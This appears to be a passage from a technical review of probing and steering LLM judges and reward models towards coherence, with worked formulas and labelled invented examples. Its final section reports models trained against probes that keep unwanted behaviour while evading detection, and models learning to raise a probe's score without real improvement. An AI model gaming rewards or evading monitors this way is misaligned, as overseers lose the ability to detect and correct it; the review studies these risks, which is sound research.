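Coherence scores hardly fell in the harder version, which Huo and colleagues took as a sign that reward models already capture coherence well. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers gave the same answer every time. A balanced test set, or a measure such as balanced accuracy, would show whether any of the classifiers had found a signal.

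The labels also mix coherence with clarity. A response counts as coherent only if it has the top rating, which requires it to be perfectly clear and free of contradictions. The rating just below allows for "one or two places where the wording is confusing", and the simpler version of the test counts such responses as incoherent. A clumsy response that makes sense could therefore share a label with a fluent one that contradicts itself. Even a very accurate classifier trained on these labels might be detecting bad wording.

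Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each one to train a chat model. The more accurately a reward model's hidden states predicted a quality, the more often GPT-4 preferred the resulting chat model's responses on that quality, with correlations above 0.8. But more training data may have improved every quality at once. The result is specific to coherence only if a reward model's accuracy on coherence predicts the resulting chat model's coherence better than its accuracy on the other qualities does.

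### Recovering preference is not recovering coherence

The other three studies tested whether hidden states predict overall quality, preference or a rating. As with reward models, a probe can predict people's preferences well by detecting only fluency or only coherence, since the two usually go together. Suppose that of 100 pairs, the preferred response is both more fluent and more coherent in 80, more coherent but less fluent in 10, and more fluent but less coherent in the other 10. A probe that detected only fluency would be right on 90 pairs, and so would one that detected only coherence. The two probes would disagree only on the 20 pairs in which the qualities conflict, and average accuracy over all 100 pairs would not show that difference.

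Mukherjee and Sitaram subtracted the effects of length and formatting, but the features they list don't include grammaticality or natural wording, so some of the remaining signal could be fluency. In LLMBar the better-looking response is the worse one, so a crude preference for polish is an unlikely explanation. But a response can also be worse because it ignores the instructions while making perfect sense, so the signal may not reflect coherence.

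Feldhus and colleagues built a direction from ratings of grammaticality. When they added it to the same models' hidden states, it also raised the models' ratings of logical consistency and helpfulness. The direction seems to represent something even more general than quality, something like "give this a high score", whatever the question. Finding such a direction in a judge while it rates coherence would show that the judge is about to give a high rating, but not that the text is coherent.

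*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) comes closer to varying coherence alone. It shuffles the sentences in a collection of documents and compares a model's hidden states for the shuffled and original collections after a prompt about coherence. The difference grew as more sentences moved, while a comparison of word counts found almost no difference. The model's predicted next words shifted towards "incoherent" but didn't give a clear verdict, and one common continuation was "incoherent or coherent". The hidden states separated the collections better than these predictions did.

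Here too, the model's hidden states are more informative than its output, and this time the grammar within each sentence stays the same. But the method compares whole collections of documents, so it doesn't show that anyone could score a single document this way. Shuffling also breaks the links between neighbouring sentences, as in the earlier shuffle tests.

A more direct test would give a judge the four versions of the kettle sentence, along with many similar families of sentences, and record its hidden states just before it gives each coherence score. The experimenter would train a probe to separate sense from nonsense using only fluent sentences, then test it on clumsy ones from other families. The probe should also rank the clumsy sentence about the kettle above the fluent one about the staircase. If it does so when the judge's written scores reverse that ranking, the judge's hidden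 states contain information about coherence that its scores do not reflect.

Running the existing preference probes on the kettle and staircase sentences, without retraining, would also show whether the probes' scores depend more on coherence or fluency when the two conflict. The probes transfer poorly between benchmarks, so their scores might depend on neither.

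## Steering a judge or reward model towards coherence

If a judge's hidden states separate coherent text from incoherent text better than its scores do, a developer could edit those states so that coherence affects the scores more. They could strengthen a direction that encodes coherence, or suppress the directions that encode style.

The usual steering formula, which adds the same vector to every hidden state, is poorly suited to this. Suppose the last layer of a reward model computes the score $r = w \cdot h + b$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state gives

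$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = r + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

Every text gains the same amount, so their order stays the same. At an earlier layer the effect can differ between texts, but nothing ensures that the coherent ones gain more. To make coherence count for more, the developer has to exaggerate the differences between texts. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state over many texts and $v$ a coherence direction of length 1. Then strengthening means

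$$h' = h + \gamma\,[(h - \mu) \cdot v]\, v$$

With $\gamma = 1$, each text's distance from the average along $v$ doubles. Suppressing a style direction $u$, also of length 1, means

$$h' = h - [(h - \mu) \cdot u]\, u$$

which gives every text the same, average amount of that style.

Strengthening suits a model that detects the incoherence but gives it too little weight. It can't help a model that never detects the incoherence, and it has no effect if the score doesn't depend on $v$ ($w \cdot v = 0$).

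### Moving a judge's scores up and down

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough steering experiment on judges. The experiment used 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, with answers from six strong models, and added cues that should not affect the score. One cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Others concerned the answer's length, its citations or its author. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

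Unfavourable cues generally lowered the scores, while most favourable ones had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the note about unhappy reviewers lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered its score, by 0.46 points. Xu, Li and colleagues count any such change as bias because the answer is the same, though a judge might reasonably treat reviewers' opinions as evidence.

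To find a direction for each bias, they compared the last token's hidden state with and without the cue, using only pairs in which the score had moved at least 2 points the expected way. They estimated each direction in six ways. Three summarised the differences within pairs, for example by averaging them, and three found a boundary between biased and ordinary hidden states. Estimates of the same type pointed almost the same way, with cosines of at least 0.91, where 1 means identical. Between the two types, cosines were only 0.55 to 0.65. Each bias spread over about three to five dimensions in a late layer, but they steered along one direction at a time.

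Xu, Li and colleagues added a bias direction to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for an ordinary answer, which made the model score the answer as if the cue were there. The table shows how far the scores moved, measured as the average number of points they must shift to turn one distribution of scores into the other. As controls, they used directions for other biases and random directions, both at the same strength.

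| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Another bias's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Remarks about revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across six cues, the bias direction moved scores 5.9 to 11.1 times as far as random directions did on average. The paper's abstract describes this as an order of magnitude, which is true of only one cue. Still, the effect clearly comes from more than disrupting the model.

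In the middle column, a direction for the wrong bias had 39% to 45% of the effect of the right one, so these directions probably share something general, such as "give this a lower score". Choosing pairs by how far their scores moved makes such overlap more likely. A direction found for coherence could have the same problem. Feldhus and colleagues found a similarly general direction when they steered judges with ratings of grammaticality.

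Subtracting the direction also worked, undoing 45% to 54% of the shift on held-out answers for three kinds of cue, compared with 9% to 15% when a language model rewrote the answers to remove the cue. But Xu, Li and colleagues applied this correction only to answers whose scores the cue had lowered. A developer grading new texts wouldn't know which ones needed it.

The directions also helped predict a judge's errors. A simple classifier that used only each answer's position along them predicted whether a cue would lower the answer's score by at least a point. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. This is evidence that the directions carry over to new material, but it doesn't test whether they can be used to correct the errors.

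### Switching off formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried the other approach, suppressing style, on reward models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown such as headings and bold type and the other in plain text. They then passed the reward model's hidden states through an existing sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were more active on the formatted version.

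They ranked the features by the average difference in activation divided by its variability. A feature that rises by 0.5 in every pair therefore ranks above one that rises by 2 in a quarter of the pairs and not at all in the rest, although both rise by 0.5 on average. They took the top ten features, set them to zero and rebuilt the hidden state:

$$h' = D(z'), \qquad z'_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is one of the ten features} \\ z_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

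Here $z$ holds the feature activations and $D$ is the autoencoder's decoder. Sun and colleagues tested six Llama-based reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse answers at different levels of style. The table gives the six models' average accuracy.

| Setting | Which answer has the richer style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | the better one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
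| Hard | the worse one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy should fall in the easy setting, because style had been helping the reward models there, but the small loss in the normal setting is a drawback. The gap between easy and hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of style's influence remained.

Sun and colleagues also tried steering without an autoencoder. They computed the average difference between formatted and plain responses and subtracted it from the hidden states. Average accuracy across the six models ended between 47.6% and 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. In one reward model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% in the easy setting and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% in the hard one, so the model had switched to preferring plain answers.

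They conclude that sparse features are necessary because a plain difference vector mixes format with content. That may be right, but their comparison put the difference vector at a disadvantage by subtracting the whole average difference from every response, including plain ones with no formatting to remove. The suppression formula above would make the comparison fairer because it removes only each response's component along the direction.

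Formatting is also easier to isolate than fluency. Most of the features that responded to it were in layers 1 to 3, and one responded just to the asterisks that mark bold type. The autoencoders were trained on the base Llama model and reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well only up to layer 9 of 32. Wang and colleagues' grammar probes worked best between about a third and two-thirds of the way through a model, which is mostly beyond layer 9, so suppressing clumsy or polished wording would probably require an autoencoder trained on the reward model itself.

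The method did work on one other aspect of style, politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### A score built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model from the start. Their model, called SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama model's layers and feeds the final token's hidden state into a sparse autoencoder. The score is a weighted sum of the feature activations:

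$$r = \sum_{i} w_i z_i$$

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses sets the weights. GPT-4o then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight.

A developer can then change a single weight. Because most features are inactive on any given text, this affects only the texts that activate that weight's feature. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other responses. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 68.4 for a version of SARM with a randomly initialised encoder.

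Nobody has reported a SARM feature that detects text that doesn't make sense. If there were one, making its weight more negative would be an ideal way to steer towards coherence. Hardy and Padó's search for a single feature that detects grammatical errors mostly failed. Feature labels can also be misleading. A feature that GPT-4o labelled derogatory and offensive also responded to a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar, and its negative weight lowers the joke's score.

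*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to edit a reward model's training data instead of its scores. The same approach could work for coherence, by removing pairs in which people preferred the less coherent response.

### An experiment on coherence itself

No published study seems to have steered a judge or reward model towards coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models that score short answers, but towards personality traits. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a model's activations on a few examples to make it score outputs on a chosen criterion, which could be coherence.

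Research on steering often uses the word "coherence", usually for a check that steered text is still readable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) defines it as fluency, structure and grammaticality. *ORBIT* (2026) defines it as a combination of grammatical form, consistency and responsiveness to the question. Fluent nonsense could score well under the first definition, so a high score is weak evidence that the text makes sense.

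A direct test could start from the two-by-two grid of sentences about the kettle and the staircase. The experimenter would write several hundred such families and record the hidden state at the end of each text. Let $h_{fs}$, $h_{fn}$, $h_{cs}$ and $h_{cn}$ be the average hidden states for fluent sense, fluent nonsense, clumsy sense and clumsy nonsense. The directions for coherence and fluency are

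$$v_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{fs} - h_{fn}) + (h_{cs} - h_{cn})\big], \qquad v_f = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{fs} - h_{cs}) + (h_{fn} - h_{cn})\big]$$

The experimenter then subtracts the part of $v_c$ that lies along $v_f$, as Li and Kim did with their grammar vectors.

An example with invented numbers shows what should happen. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and the averages are (2, 4) for fluent sense, (−2, 2) for fluent nonsense, (2, −2) for clumsy sense and (−2, −4) for clumsy nonsense. Then $v_c = (4, 2)$ and $v_f = (0, 6)$. Their dot product is 12 and the squared length of $v_f$ is 36, so removing fluency leaves

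$$(4, 2) - \tfrac{12}{36}\,(0, 6) = (4, 0)$$

The cleaned coherence direction is therefore the first entry. Suppose the reward model computes $r = 5 + 0.25x + 0.5y$ from entries $x$ and $y$, which gives polish more weight than coherence. The table shows invented scores after three interventions: adding 2 to the first entry of every text, tripling the first entry ($\gamma = 2$), and suppressing fluency.

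| Text | Original score | Same vector added | Coherence tripled | Fluency suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent sense | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Fluent nonsense | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Clumsy sense | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Clumsy nonsense | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Fluent nonsense initially scores one point higher than clumsy but coherent text. Adding the same vector to every text leaves it ahead, while strengthening coherence or suppressing fluency puts it one point behind. Suppressing fluency also means that good writing no longer raises the score. It halves the gap between coherent and incoherent text from 2 points to 1, because part of the coherence difference lay along the fluency direction.

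A real experiment would need controls, because something other than coherence could cause the reversal. Random directions, scaled to move the hidden states equally far, are a weak control by themselves, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to whatever determines the score. A direction for overall quality, built from good and bad answers on other topics, would be a stronger control.

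The test also needs texts that are unexpected but coherent, such as the story in which a mistaken rumour explains the cheeseburger. The next table gives invented score changes under three explanations of what the strengthened direction represents.

| Text | Coherence | Expectedness of the event | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent nonsense | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Clumsy sense | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
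| Unexpected but coherent | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Only the last row can separate the first two explanations, because in the original four cells the kettle sentence is both more coherent and more expected than the staircase sentence. As with a probe, the test should also include kinds of nonsense that weren't used to build the directions.

Steering would have a simple competitor, which is to add a coherence probe's reading to the original score. At the last layer of a reward model, the two are the same thing, because strengthening $v$ changes the score by

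$$\gamma\,(w \cdot v)\,[(h - \mu) \cdot v]$$

which is a constant times the probe's reading. Steering an earlier layer is worth the trouble only if it beats this sum on new texts.

### Penalising surprise and harming other judgements

Steering with a direction that partly tracks how expected an event is would lower scores for metaphor, fantasy and plot twists. This could do more harm than good even if the direction were fairly accurate, because deliberate strangeness may be more common than incoherence. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 stories contradict themselves and 300 are strange on purpose. If steering lowers the scores of 80% of the contradictory stories and 20% of the strange ones, it penalises 40 bad stories and 60 good ones. Anyone planning to use such a direction would need to measure these proportions on their own texts.

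Directions built from isolated sentences are especially risky here, because a judge steered with them might mark down a fantasy story for following its own rules. Building the directions from texts with context, including fiction and poetry, would reduce this risk. A developer could also steer the judge only when it scores coherence, and not when it scores originality or literary quality.

Steering can also damage unrelated judgements. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in one reward model and switched them off in another. The second model's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% in the hard setting but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% in the easy one, and its average fell by 6.5 points. A direction that works in one evaluator therefore needs to be tested again in another, on maths, code and safety as well as on stories.

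If a judge writes out its reasons before giving a score, steering can also garble those reasons. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score of generated text was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting alone.

### Training a model to please a probe

The risk grows when a developer uses the scores to train another model. A grader that makes a few mistakes on ordinary texts can be good enough to rank them, but training may lead the model to produce more of the texts that the grader wrongly scores highly. A reward for coherence might teach the model to write short, bland sentences about familiar events, or to repeat itself so that nothing conflicts.

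Using probes as rewards has had mixed results. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors, using probes to reward good corrections. The full system, which also uses probes to find likely errors as the model writes, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted. Another 35 came from the effect that inserting corrections had on the rest of the text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

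The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. The reward also included separate scores for whether answers were legible and on topic. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still learn to evade the probes with more training.

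In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes to check science answers against a list of criteria. They compared the probes' accuracy on a fixed set of answers with the results of using the probes as a reward. The model they trained scored 0.232 at the start.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on fixed answers (F1) | Trained model's score |
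|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on Qwen3 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on Qwen3 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on Qwen3 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts of Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The model trained with the most accurate probe performed worst among the trained models. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same high reward, which left little difference to learn from. GPT-4o supplied both the probes' training labels and the final scores, so the improvement could partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences. In a blind comparison, however, members of the research team preferred the answers of the model trained with the 1.7B probe to the original model's answers in 72 of 100 cases.

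Other results are less encouraging. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models penalised by a probe often kept the unwanted behaviour while the probe stopped detecting it. The probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how reliable it would remain. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which training against probes produced either real improvement or evasion, depending on the set-up.

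A steered reward model is normally a separate, frozen model that reads only the finished text. This is an advantage because the model in training can change the reward model's hidden states only by writing something different. It can still find texts that the reward model misjudges. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) also applies its probes to a frozen model, and it combines several probes to limit overfitting to the quirks of any one. For coherence, each probe could be trained on a different kind of nonsense, and the lowest probe score could be the reward.

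None of these precautions removes the need for human readers. A developer could have people rate the coherence of texts the model wrote before and after training, without telling them which are which. If the reward has risen and the human ratings haven't, the model has learned to raise the probe's score without writing more coherently.
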